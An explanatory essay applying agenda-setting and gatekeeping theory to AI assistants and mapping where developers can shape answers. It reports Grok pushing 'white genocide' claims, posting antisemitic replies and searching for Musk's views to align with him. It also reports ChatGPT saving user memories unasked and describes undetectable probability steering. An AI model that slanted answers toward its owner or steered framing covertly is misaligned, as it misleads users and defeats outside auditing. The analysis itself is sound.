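# Agenda-setting power of AI assistants: how to measure it and which checks on editors could apply

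## What agenda-setting and gatekeeping mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. They answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web, and search engines now show similar AI summaries above their lists of links. Any such answer about public affairs mentions some issues and omits others, cites a few sources out of thousands, and leads with one angle. Newspaper and broadcast news editors used to make these choices for whole populations, and from the 1920s onward writers and social scientists developed a theory of the power this gave them. In that theory, agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about them. Gatekeeping is selecting which of the available information reaches an audience.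 The companies that train and operate assistants, their developers, may now hold the power that editors once had. Judging whether they do requires knowing what that power was and how researchers showed it existed.

### Lippmann, Cohen and Chapel Hill

The American journalist Walter Lippmann opened his book *Public Opinion* with an island that no telegraph cable reached. In September 1914, six weeks into a war between their countries, its English, French and German residents were still living as friends because the mail steamer had not yet brought the news. Lippmann (1922), in *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, argued that everyone is in the islanders' position to some degree. The real environment is "too big, too complex, and too fleeting for direct acquaintance", so people act on a simplified picture of it, which he called a pseudo-environment. The news supplies much of that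 picture when people cannot see events for themselves.

For some decades, researchers paid little attention to Lippmann's idea. In the 1940s they looked for evidence that propaganda changed people's minds, and mostly found that it strengthened preferences people already had. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the idea its standard wording when he wrote that the press may often fail to change people's opinions, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". For example, a newspaper may change no reader's view on foreign policy and still determine whether its readers worry about the subject at all.

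McCombs and Shaw, two journalism professors at the University of North Carolina, turned Cohen's remark into a hypothesis during the 1968 presidential campaign. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they drew names at random from the voter rolls of five Chapel Hill precincts and interviewed 100 people who had not definitely decided how to vote, reasoning that they would be the most open to campaign information. Interviewers asked each person for the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw measured the voters' agenda by counting how often voters named each issue.

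The press agenda came from the nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four North Carolina newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening newscasts of CBS and NBC. Coders sorted their coverage from 12 September to 6 October into 15 categories and divided it into major and minor items by space, position and airtime. A television story counted as major if it ran at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. McCombs and Shaw then correlated the emphasis the press gave each main issue with the emphasis voters gave it. The coefficient was +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect positive correlation.

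Those figures need some discounting because the published tables single out only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights). Each coefficient therefore probably rests on a handful of points, and a near-perfect fit is much easier to get with so few than with fifty. McCombs and Shaw's results also varied by outlet. For major items, the correlation with voters' concerns was .96 for the *New York Times*, .63 for CBS and only .30 for each of the two news magazines.

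McCombs and Shaw did rule out fairly well the competing account that voters mainly notice news about their own side. If that account were right, the concerns of someone leaning toward Nixon should track the coverage of Nixon's party. Among the 45 respondents who leaned toward a candidate, voters' concerns matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own party in 18 of 24 comparisons.

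McCombs and Shaw could not show that the press had shaped voters' concerns. A high correlation would also appear if editors printed what already worried their readers, or if both were reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw conceded that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but argued that the press was the likelier cause. Few voters ever saw a candidate in person, so they had no independent view of the campaign to react to. Journalists and their audiences usually disagreed about what was newsworthy, so pandering was unlikely to produce a near-perfect match. Five of the nine news sources were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill, so the town's voters are very unlikely to have set their agenda. These arguments are good but don't prove causation, and the case depends heavily on the claim that voters had no other view of the campaign.

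### Changing the news to see whether concern follows

The obvious way to settle the direction of influence is to alter the news and measure the effect. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, did this with residents of New Haven, Connecticut, recruited through classified advertisements and paid $20 each. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first day. On each of the next four days they watched what they believed was a recording of the previous evening's network news, and on the sixth, a full day after the last broadcast, they filled in a second questionnaire. The researchers had replaced stories in the middle of the newscasts with real ones from a television archive. They randomly assigned sessions to different versions, so any later difference between the groups had to come from the news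 or from luck.

In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories, totalling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. Among those who saw the stories, defence rose from sixth to second in a list of eight national problems. Its rank did not change in the other group. In the second experiment, 44 people in three groups saw sustained coverage of defence, pollution or inflation, with one problem per group. Pollution rose from fifth to second and defence from sixth to fourth. Inflation did not move. The researchers suggest that it had little room to rise because viewers had already rated its importance at 18.5 on a scale with a maximum of 20, though they acknowledge that they reached this explanation in hindsight.

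The experimenters also looked into how the effect came about. Remembering more of the stories did not make viewers more concerned, but arguing against the stories made them less concerned. The people who argued were mostly those who knew a lot about politics, and viewers who knew little about it were the easiest to influence.

The experiment by Iyengar and colleagues was small, with 72 people in one city over one week, and they could conclude only that the effect lasted for 24 hours. A more important limitation is that the researchers told participants not to watch the network news at home that week, so that they would not notice the edits. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one source on people who had temporarily given up its closest rivals. Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters* later compared further experiments with opinion surveys and also found that coverage raises concern,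 and King, Schneer and White have since run a field experiment with real news outlets. It is now hard to doubt that coverage can make people more concerned about an issue, but it is much less certain how large the effect is when people have their usual choice of sources.

### Who decides what gets through

Agenda-setting researchers start from the finished newspaper, while gatekeeping researchers went into the newsroom to find out how its contents were chosen. Their central term comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who studied how food reaches the family table in the 1940s. As Wallace (2017) recounts in *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping*, Lewin saw food moving through channels, such as the grocery store or the garden, with gates where somebody decides whether it goes any further. Lewin added that either an impartial rule or a person "in power" may govern a gate, a distinction that matters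 for machines.

David Manning White applied the idea of gatekeeping to news in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950). For the study, the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 kept every news agency dispatch he rejected between 6 and 13 February 1949. After his pages were made up at one o'clock each night, "Mr. Gates," as White called him, wrote on each dispatch why he had rejected it, if he could remember. The agencies had sent him around 12,000 column inches, of which he printed 1,297, about a tenth.

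Some of the editor's reasons were personal. He marked one story "He's too Red", dismissed others as propaganda, and wrote "Never use this" on copy about the Townsend Plan, a pension scheme he thought dubious. Other reasons were mechanical. He marked 168 items "No space", and the later a dispatch arrived, the more likely he was to reject it with a note of that kind. On 9 February, 33 crime stories came in, but crime filled only five column inches of the pages he laid out. White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective".

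White probably overstated one editor's influence. In his own table, the three largest categories on the wire (human interest, national politics and international politics) were also the three largest in the paper, and they filled more than half of the space Mr. Gates had. When Walter Gieber studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin in 1956, he found that they were passive and made no real critical examination of what the agencies sent. In *The roots of a sociology of news*, Reese and Ballinger discuss White's study alongside one by Warren Breed, who described in 1955 how newsrooms teach reporters to follow house policy. Pamela Shoemaker and colleagues found in 2001 that newsroom routines predicted what papers printed better than reporters' personal traits did, according to a summary by the AURA Lab at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville.

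Shoemaker and Vos, in *Gatekeeping Theory* (2009), sort the influences on what becomes news into five levels: the individual, communication routines, the organisation, the social institution and the social system. A burglary might go unreported for a reason at any of these levels. The editor may find crime dull, the report may have come in after the page closed, or the owner may want a family newspaper. The police, an institution on which reporters depend, may have released nothing, or the wider culture may not treat the troubles of the victim's group as news. The people who could have decided otherwise are different in each case, and in some cases it is hard to name any.

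Search engines, news aggregators and social media feeds then took over part of the selecting. Mr. Gates judged each dispatch as it came, whereas the owner of a ranking algorithm sets the criteria in advance and the program applies them to every item. This limits the criteria to things a program can measure, and Wallace points out that journalistic quality is harder to measure than clicks and shares. *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Voinea, 2025) argues that choosing what a system should maximise is the counterpart of an editor's choice among news values, so control moves to the people who design and configure the system. Ordinary users also gained some influence, since their votes and reposts push items up, but only under rules that the platform's owner sets.

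*Agenda-Setting and Gatekeeping Theories in the Digital Age of Algorithmic Media* (2026), a review of both traditions, cites field experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election in which algorithmic ranking substantially changed users' exposure to political information compared with a chronological feed. Algorithms do not always produce a new agenda, however. Voinea cites work by Nechushtai and Lewis on Google News, which mostly gave different users the same mainstream outlets. Because each user may get a different page, outsiders can no longer check what others see by buying a copy of the newspaper. This is one reason researchers began auditing search engines with their own queries.

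### Four kinds of influence over one issue

The terms of agenda-setting theory all depend on salience. The salience of crime, for example, can mean how prominent the issue is in a source or how important it is in a person's mind. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines salience as making a piece of information "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable to audiences", and adds that prominence in a text does not guarantee prominence in the reader's mind.

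Issue agenda-setting is the transfer of salience from a source to its audience for an issue as a whole. For example, when the news covers crime more, more people think crime is an important problem. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe a Texas case that Salma Ghanem studied. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texas Poll respondents who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate was falling. Over two and a half years, public concern correlated with newspaper crime coverage at +.70. This is again a correlation, which can't by itself show that coverage caused the concern, but the falling crime rate makes it hard to argue that the press and the public were both just responding to events.

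Attribute agenda-setting concerns the features of an issue. A newspaper can cover crime mainly through its victims, locations, causes or cost, and readers may come to see the features it emphasizes as the most important. Ghanem found that stories presenting crime as a threat to the average person tracked public concern slightly more closely (+.78) than crime coverage in general, as did stories about crime in the respondents' own area or state (+.73). The differences are too small to be strong evidence, but they suggest that how a newspaper describes an issue can affect how important the issue seems.

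Framing goes further because it supports an argument. Entman defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A crime report that focuses on a man who reoffended on bail presents leniency as the problem and points toward tougher courts, while one that focuses on a closed youth club presents neglect as the problem and points toward public spending. Every sentence in both may be true. Entman holds that what a frame omits can guide readers as strongly as what it includes, and he cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on the effect of wording alone. They offered people two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22% when the same option was described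 as leaving 400 to die.

Scholars disagree about whether framing is separate from agenda-setting. McCombs treats it as a refined form of attribute agenda-setting. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, object that the mental process differs. Agenda-setting makes an issue easier to call to mind, whereas framing leads people to believe that one idea bears on another, for instance that they should think about crime in terms of bail. The dispute matters in practice because researchers can measure issues and attributes largely by counting mentions, but have to read for the argument to find a frame.

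Iyengar and Kinder define priming as "changes in the standards that people use to make political evaluations". After a month of crime stories, a voter may rate the governor mostly on crime and hardly at all on schools, without having changed her mind about the governor's record on either. The New Haven experimenters found signs of this with defence. In their second experiment, viewers' ratings of President Carter's performance on defence correlated with their overall rating of him at .88 among those who had seen the defence stories and .53 among those who had not. The results of their first experiment were more mixed, with the pattern reversing for judgements of Carter's competence.

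More recent work on network agenda-setting also covers the links between issues. News that regularly presents crime and immigration together may lead people to associate them. The 2026 review argues that recommendation algorithms now do some of this bundling to increase engagement, with no editor involved.

### Outlets that follow other outlets

Outlets also take their agenda from one another, a process called intermedia agenda-setting. McCombs and Shaw noticed that their nine sources largely agreed about what the major news was, and attributed this partly to the wire services. They cite a study by David Gold and Jerry Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press wire for all their state, national and international news. Gold and Simmons ranked the categories of news by how much the wire supplied and by how much the papers used, and found a coefficient of concordance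 of .915, where 1 is perfect agreement. The papers' rankings closely matched the wire's even though each paper had an editor who could have chosen differently. White had earlier wondered whether a wire editor could play down a story that the local radio station was playing "to the hilt".

The same question arises when an assistant bases its answer on news pages it has just fetched. Some of the answer's emphasis comes from the outlets that published those pages, or from the news agency behind them, and only the rest comes from the developer.

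### Where the effect weakens

The agenda-setting effect is an average across people who differ in their need for orientation, which researchers break down into how relevant a topic seems to someone and how uncertain they feel about it. A person who cares about crime and feels poorly informed will rely on the news more than one who is indifferent or thinks they already know enough. The well-informed viewers who argued back in New Haven fit this pattern.

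The effect also depends on direct experience. Weaver and colleagues find the evidence strongest for issues that do not touch most people's lives directly, such as foreign policy and government scandal. People notice rising grocery prices without the news. Crime falls somewhere in between, since most people know it mainly from the news but a few have experienced it themselves. The tone of coverage can even reverse the effect. During the 1990 German election campaign, the tabloid *Bild* reported more on the problems of the former East Germany, but very optimistically, and its readers came to rate those problems as less important.

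The hardest limit to assess is audience fragmentation. In 1968 supporters of three very different candidates shared something like a single agenda, apparently because they used the same few outlets. People with hundreds of sources can avoid news that bores them, and surveys have found growing disagreement over which issues matter most. The 2026 review describes a public that algorithms have split into many small ones. That split should weaken any shared agenda and the power of any single editor. The effect is less clear if many of those small publics ask the same few assistants. The split would deepen if assistants adapted their answers to each user, but it could partly reverse if they gave everyone similar answers.

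### Four conditions for power over the agenda

The press had power over the agenda to the extent that four conditions held at once, and the same four must hold for developers to have inherited that power.

The idea of discretion comes from Lewin's gatekeeper, who is "in power". Someone at the developer must be able to change the selection, but intent is not required, so the change may come from a deliberate choice about an issue or from a setting whose effect on that issue nobody foresaw. Iyengar and colleagues thought that routine and commercial pressure explained the networks' news choices better than politics did, but they still called the political consequences enormous. An editor who runs wire stories in the same proportions as the wire service sends them exercises little discretion, however many readers the paper has.

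Reach depends on how many people get public information through a channel, how often they use it, and what share of their information it provides. Mr. Gates chose news for only 30,000 families, so he could have been very wilful in his choices without changing the national agenda.

Assistants have an agenda-setting effect only if what people see in the answers changes their sense of what is important. Showing this requires comparing people who differ only in what they saw. Counting the issues in a thousand answers cannot show it, just as McCombs and Shaw could not show it by counting the stories in nine news sources.

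The last condition is a lack of alternatives. McCombs and Shaw relied on it when they argued that voters had no other view of the campaign, and the New Haven researchers created it by asking people not to watch television news at home. The test is whether someone who doubts the selection can easily find a different one, and whether people actually do. Counting the available sources is not enough. A Chapel Hill voter who distrusted one Durham paper could buy the other, but if both printed the same wire copy, the second paper was not much of an alternative.

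## Where in an AI assistant the choices are made

Discretion is harder to locate in an assistant than in a newsroom. Mr. Gates chose from a pile of dispatches at one desk. In an assistant, material can get in or be left out at about ten points between a question and its answer, and different people control those points.

By the time a user types "what is happening with immigration policy?", the developer has already made some of the choices that affect the answer. It assembled the training data, the text from which the model learned what immigration policy is and how people argue about it. In a later stage called post-training, it used example answers and ratings to shape what kind of answer the model tends to give. It also wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

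The model either answers a question from what it has learned or searches the web. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more queries. A question about immigration might become "asylum rule change" and "deportation figures", which would leave out work visas. The search system looks for matches in its index, the collection of pages it can reach. A ranking program orders the matches and passes the top few to the model. The model then writes the answer, cites some of the pages, and may suggest follow-up questions that lead further into one part of the subject.

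The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Point of selection | Who controls it | What an outsider can see | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's data staff, and owners who license or withhold text | Very little | Months, with a new model |
| Post-training | The developer's staff and the people who rate answers | The resulting behaviour, and any rules the developer publishes | Weeks to months |
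| System prompt | A few of the developer's staff | The text, if the developer publishes it or it leaks | Minutes |
| Whether to search | The model, within the developer's settings | Usually whether the answer has links | Hours to days |
| Search queries | The model, under its training and prompt | Sometimes the queries, if the assistant displays them | Hours to days |
| Index | The search provider, and publishers that license or block | Announced deals, but not the full contents | Days |
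| Ranking | The developer and any outside search engine | Only the sources that come out on top | Hours to days |
| Writing | The model, under its prompt and any steering | The finished text | Minutes for the prompt, longer for the model |
| Citations | The model and the designers of the interface | The links, but not the pages it read and left out | Hours to days |
| Follow-up questions | The developer's product staff, through the model | The suggestions | Hours to days |

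### What the model learned before the question

Developers can choose training data only from what they can get. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, describe how Google won a bankruptcy auction in August 2026 for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a failed American carrier. Google stood to receive about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages for $10 million, though the sale was not yet final when they wrote. Healthy companies don't sell such records, so what a model learns about how businesses work may come disproportionately from failed ones. Klonick and DiResta don't know how much weight Google would give the material. Outsiders also don't know how much any body of text contributed to what a model learned about immigration.

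That picture matters most when the assistant does not search. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that most of ChatGPT's answers to logged-out free users involved no search. An answer about immigration policy written without a search can be months out of date, and it has no fetched page to cite. The proportion is probably lower for questions about current events, where the need for fresh information is obvious. Still, a setting that made searching rarer for people who don't pay would change what a very large group sees, even if the sources stayed the same.

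Post-training shapes a model's habits more than its knowledge of facts. It affects whether an answer about immigration opens with the number of border crossings or the latest court ruling, and whether it sets out both parties' positions. This can happen without the developer writing a rule about immigration, because preferences the model learned from ratings on thousands of other subjects will carry over. The closest parallel in a newsroom is the house policy that Warren Breed saw reporters absorb without anyone spelling it out. Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but those rules don't show what the model actually learned from the ratings.

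### Changes to Grok's instructions

Far fewer people need to cooperate to change a system prompt. The best evidence of what such a change can do comes from Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In February 2025 an edit to a few lines of its prompt made Grok suppress sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

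The next change altered which issues Grok raised. On 14 May 2025, users who asked about unrelated matters, such as why companies struggle to replace business software, received replies about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In an explanation that VentureBeat published in full, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or disclose the new line.

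Grok posts these replies publicly on X, so the change put one subject into other people's conversations about software, something no newspaper editor could have done. Users noticed the change within a day because the replies were so out of place. If the same person had added a line that applied only to questions about immigration, the replies would have been on topic and the change much harder to notice.

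A third episode began over the 4 July weekend, when xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison's best guess was that the cause was the new line, along with one telling Grok to assume that the media were biased.

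xAI's own investigation pointed elsewhere. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted its statement that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, xAI's staff ran repeated experiments on the prompt. They blamed three lines, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to reflect the tone of the post and to keep its replies engaging. Willison then checked the first of these against the history of xAI's published prompts and could not find it. Outsiders had been reading a text that was not the full set of instructions in use.

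The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt change alone could explain the episode, since a small edit does not push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, both stages were responsible, because the old instructions triggered the behaviour and xAI's training had left the model open to it.

Publication helps when it is timely and complete. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat products, with an archive that Willison traces back to July 2024, so anyone can compare versions. As the July episode shows, this check works only if the published text is the one the model receives.

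### A search for the owner's opinion

Grok 4, which xAI released in the same month, showed how much can depend on the search query. When users asked about contested subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The Decoder described a case, first reported by TechCrunch, in which Grok was asked about US immigration policy and recorded the step "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". It did no such search when asked about the best type of mango.

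xAI's explanation was that Grok, when someone asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. On that account nobody had told it to consult the owner. Willison records the remedy, a new line in the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The company had it in place within a week of the release.

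This case supports leaving intent out of the definition of discretion. The tilt toward Musk was apparently an accident, but xAI could remove it by adding a sentence and could also have chosen to leave it. Outsiders learned of it only because Grok displayed its reasoning and search queries. If an assistant had hidden them, its answer's resemblance to Musk's view would have looked like a coincidence.

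### Licences and stale pages

The index determines which accounts of immigration policy an assistant can retrieve. Some publishers block AI companies' crawlers, and others sign contracts with those companies. On 30 November 2026 Apple announced partnerships to include reporting from the Associated Press, BBC, CNN, *The Washington Post*, *The Guardian*, *USA TODAY* and others in answers from its assistant, Siri AI. Apple disclosed no financial terms, according to Plainspoke's *Friday, December 4, 2026* (2026). An American newspaper that took its national news from one wire service made a similar choice of sources, although its readers could see the agency's name on each story. Apple says Siri AI's answers link to their sources.

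It is uncertain whether a licensing deal makes a publisher more prominent in an assistant's answers. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports on an industry study by Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, which found that news pages from publishers with OpenAI contracts averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations each in June 2026, compared with 6.9 for pages from other publishers. OpenAI may have favoured its partners, or it may have signed publishers whose pages people would have needed anyway. The study found no comparable advantage for Google's and Perplexity's licensees on those companies' own products, so if contracts do raise a publisher's visibility, they don't do so everywhere.

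A page can also stay in the index after its owner stops maintaining it. Klonick and DiResta found that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, appears not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026, while more than 13,000 suggested corrections waited in a queue. They cite an estimate that about 356,000 AI citations had linked to it, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. An assistant that relied on Grokipedia for immigration policy in August would have cited an account no more recent than April.

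### Sources that suddenly disappear from ChatGPT

The largest documented shifts in 2026 seem to have happened in ranking. In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the same publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. Google announces its core updates, which are broad changes to its ranking system, but OpenAI had announced nothing comparable.

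The publishers' Google rankings stayed stable, so their pages probably hadn't deteriorated or gone offline. This suggests that the cause was ChatGPT's own selection, although a publisher that blocked OpenAI's crawler but not Google's would show the same pattern. "Up to 90%" is also the worst case, not the typical one. Even so, a newspaper editor who dropped most of one news agency's copy overnight would have been making a major editorial decision, and readers might have noticed the missing credit lines.

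Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, found that the share of ChatGPT Search citations going to Reddit, the discussion site, fell from an average of 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August 2026 to 0.52% between 14 and 17 August. Klonick and DiResta point out that the slide began on 8 August, the day ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches. But according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), Promptwatch's technical chief told readers to treat the size of the drop as provisional because the company could not rule out a fault in its data collection. Promptwatch also recorded smaller falls for Reddit over the same period in Google's AI Overviews (11%) and AI Mode (31%), so some of the cause may lie outside ChatGPT.

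From late July 2025, Reddit's ChatGPT citations rose by 87% while visits from ChatGPT to websites fell. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic (Do You See That?)* quoted the search analyst Glenn Gabe's conclusion that OpenAI "can turn the dials". In September, Reddit's share fell from roughly 10% to around 2%. One popular explanation was that Google had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time, which would have hidden many Reddit pages from anyone relying on those results. The analytics firm Semrush thought this change too small to explain the whole drop and suggested that OpenAI had also rebalanced its sources.

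If the Google explanation is even partly right, an engineering decision at one company changed what a competitor's users read, and probably nobody at either company was thinking about the public agenda. Not every such shift is editorial policy at OpenAI. But the developer still makes the final decision, because it can adjust its own ranking to offset a change elsewhere or let the change stand.

Changes in the mix of sources can directly affect an answer about immigration. In Southern's October data, government health, research and regulator sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation ranks, while explainer sites fell. Relying on official pages may make answers more accurate, but a government department's page about its own border policy will tend to cover what the department wants to discuss.

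### Steering an answer while the model writes it

A developer could also influence the answer while the model is writing it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a formal account of how this could happen and why outsiders would struggle to prove it.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then drawing one. The operator's software can alter those probabilities after the model has calculated them and before the draw. In Camargo's notation, slightly simplified, the altered probability is

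P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ · s(w))

Here P(w) is the model's own probability for the word w, and s(w) is a score that is higher for words that suit the operator's preferred angle. The strength of the intervention is λ, and when λ is zero the probabilities don't change. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose an answer about immigration is equally likely to open with border enforcement or with labour shortages, and treat each opening as a single word. With λ at 1, a score of 0.47 for enforcement multiplies its probability by 1.6, and a score of −0.92 for labour multiplies its probability by 0.4. Enforcement now opens 80% of answers and labour 20%. Each answer can still be accurate, and the labour opening appears too often to be called banned. Outright censorship would reduce the labour opening's probability to zero, and an outsider might eventually notice the omission.

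Camargo then proves that answers alone cannot reveal this kind of steering. For any target set of probabilities Q that uses only words the model could already have produced, setting s(w) to (1/λ) · log(Q(w)/P(w)) turns the model's probabilities into exactly Q. If another company trained a model to produce Q without steering, the two systems would answer every question with the same frequencies, so no number of test questions could tell them apart. Camargo calls this the Inference Attribution Problem and extends the reasoning to hidden prompts, retrieval and post-training, which can also produce overlapping behaviour.

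The proof is simple, as Camargo acknowledges, and it covers only an observer who has nothing but the answers. Outsiders often know more. If an assistant's behaviour changes sharply in a week when its developer released no new model, the prompt, the index or the ranking is a more likely cause than training. Response times, access to the model's word probabilities, or experiments that vary one component at a time can narrow down the cause further. A hidden prompt can also leak, and a fetched page can show up in the wording of an answer, but post-training and direct changes to probabilities leave no text behind.

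Camargo documents no assistant that steers its answers toward a political angle in this way, and presents state-ordered framing and undisclosed commercial influence as hypothetical scenarios. Google's SynthID-Text does use the technique at scale, adjusting word probabilities to leave a statistical watermark in machine-written text. It is unknown whether any company uses a similar method to favour a frame.

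Outside researchers often test a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, because it is easier to automate than the app. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a paper that tested whether the API, or Google's results, could stand in for ChatGPT's citations. Both matched the cited websites more often than the exact pages. Someone who audits the API may therefore learn roughly which outlets ChatGPT cites on immigration but get the particular articles wrong.

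Comparing products avoids part of the attribution problem because it doesn't require identifying which stage is responsible. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the latest news on the same 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025. Anthropic's model favoured institutional and civil-society sites, OpenAI's leaned toward more factual and more right-leaning outlets, and Google's tilted modestly left. The news was the same for all three, so most of the difference must come from somewhere in the systems.

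### Memory and personalisation

Assistants increasingly keep notes about their users, and these notes can affect every stage from the search query onward. If ChatGPT has stored that someone is applying for a work visa, it may interpret a question about immigration policy as one about visa rules. Another user asking the same question, with a stored interest in border security, may get an answer about enforcement.

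*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes, which OpenAI calls memories. They came from 80 regular ChatGPT users, recruited online and mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The researchers searched the preceding messages for words such as "remember" or "save" and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked. The search will have missed some indirect requests, but not enough to change the overall finding. About 28% of the memories contained personal data, and 52% contained psychological information, including users' desires and beliefs. A language model did much of the classifying.

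Personalisation gives users some control that newspaper readers never had, because they can inspect and delete their saved memories. It is harder for them to see how a memory changed a particular answer, since they would have to ask again without it. Outside researchers face a bigger obstacle, because a fresh account shows them an answer that few regular users may receive, and they cannot see the answers those users get. Camargo also describes how a developer could adjust the strength of steering to each user's estimated receptiveness, again as a possibility and not as a known practice at any company.

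### When nobody has asked

When a user asks about immigration, the user has chosen the subject, and the assistant mainly influences which aspects of it stand out. In May 2025, Grok raised a subject that users had not asked about, but this was a malfunction. In daily briefings and notifications, the software is designed to choose the subject as well.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse for some paying customers in September 2025. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) described it as giving each user five to ten cards a day with news, research and other updates. ChatGPT did the research overnight. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* lists its inputs: the user's memories, thumbs up or down on earlier cards, direct requests, connected apps such as email, and "News & trends", which included subjects adjacent to those the user had explored. Pulse worked only with memory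 switched on.

The last of those signals gave OpenAI the most editorial discretion. A user's chats limit what counts as relevant to them, but "timely" and "adjacent" are the kind of standards an editor uses to fill a front page, and the user could not see which items had almost been chosen.

OpenAI has since moved to retire Pulse and replace it with scheduled tasks, in which users tell ChatGPT what to prepare and when. In the forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a user shared a prompt from Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team for recreating the briefing. It instructs ChatGPT to review the user's chats, memories and any connected email and calendar, and to choose four to six items, giving priority to next steps on the user's projects. Users can now read and rewrite the selection rules, which gives them back some discretion. But many will probably paste the prompt unchanged,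 and the model still applies it.

Other companies are moving in the same direction. In May 2026 Google introduced Daily Brief in its Gemini app, which draws on the user's calendar and Gemini chats, and in September made it free in the US (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. From 28 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dot could text its user unasked with updates that might be relevant, at first in a test for US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan.

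These products are still quite unlike a front page. They draw mainly on the user's own life, and a briefing about a dental appointment and a delayed flight sets no public agenda. Two neighbours also receive different briefings, so a decision by OpenAI about what counts as news would reach them in different forms, if at all. But a briefing also reaches people who would never have asked about immigration, and their sense of what matters is the easiest to change, since the well-informed viewers in New Haven were the hardest to influence.

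## Measuring how much people rely on assistants

A developer's control over an assistant's answers can shape public attention only if people rely on those answers to learn about public affairs. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Researchers can ask people whether they use an assistant at all, look things up with it, get news from it, or use it as their main source of news. The share who say yes falls steeply from the first question to the last.

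The widest international figures come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, whose annual Digital News Report (2026) used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its separate *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September, according to fg-zettelkasten's research notes on the study, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

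The table combines results from both. The results of the nine-country study appear in Simon (2026), *AI is becoming an information gateway*, an article by one of the study's co-authors. The 2025 figure for weekly use is from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). The last two rows are from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Digital News Report.

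| What people reported | 2025 | 2026 | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week | – | 57% | Generative AI and News |
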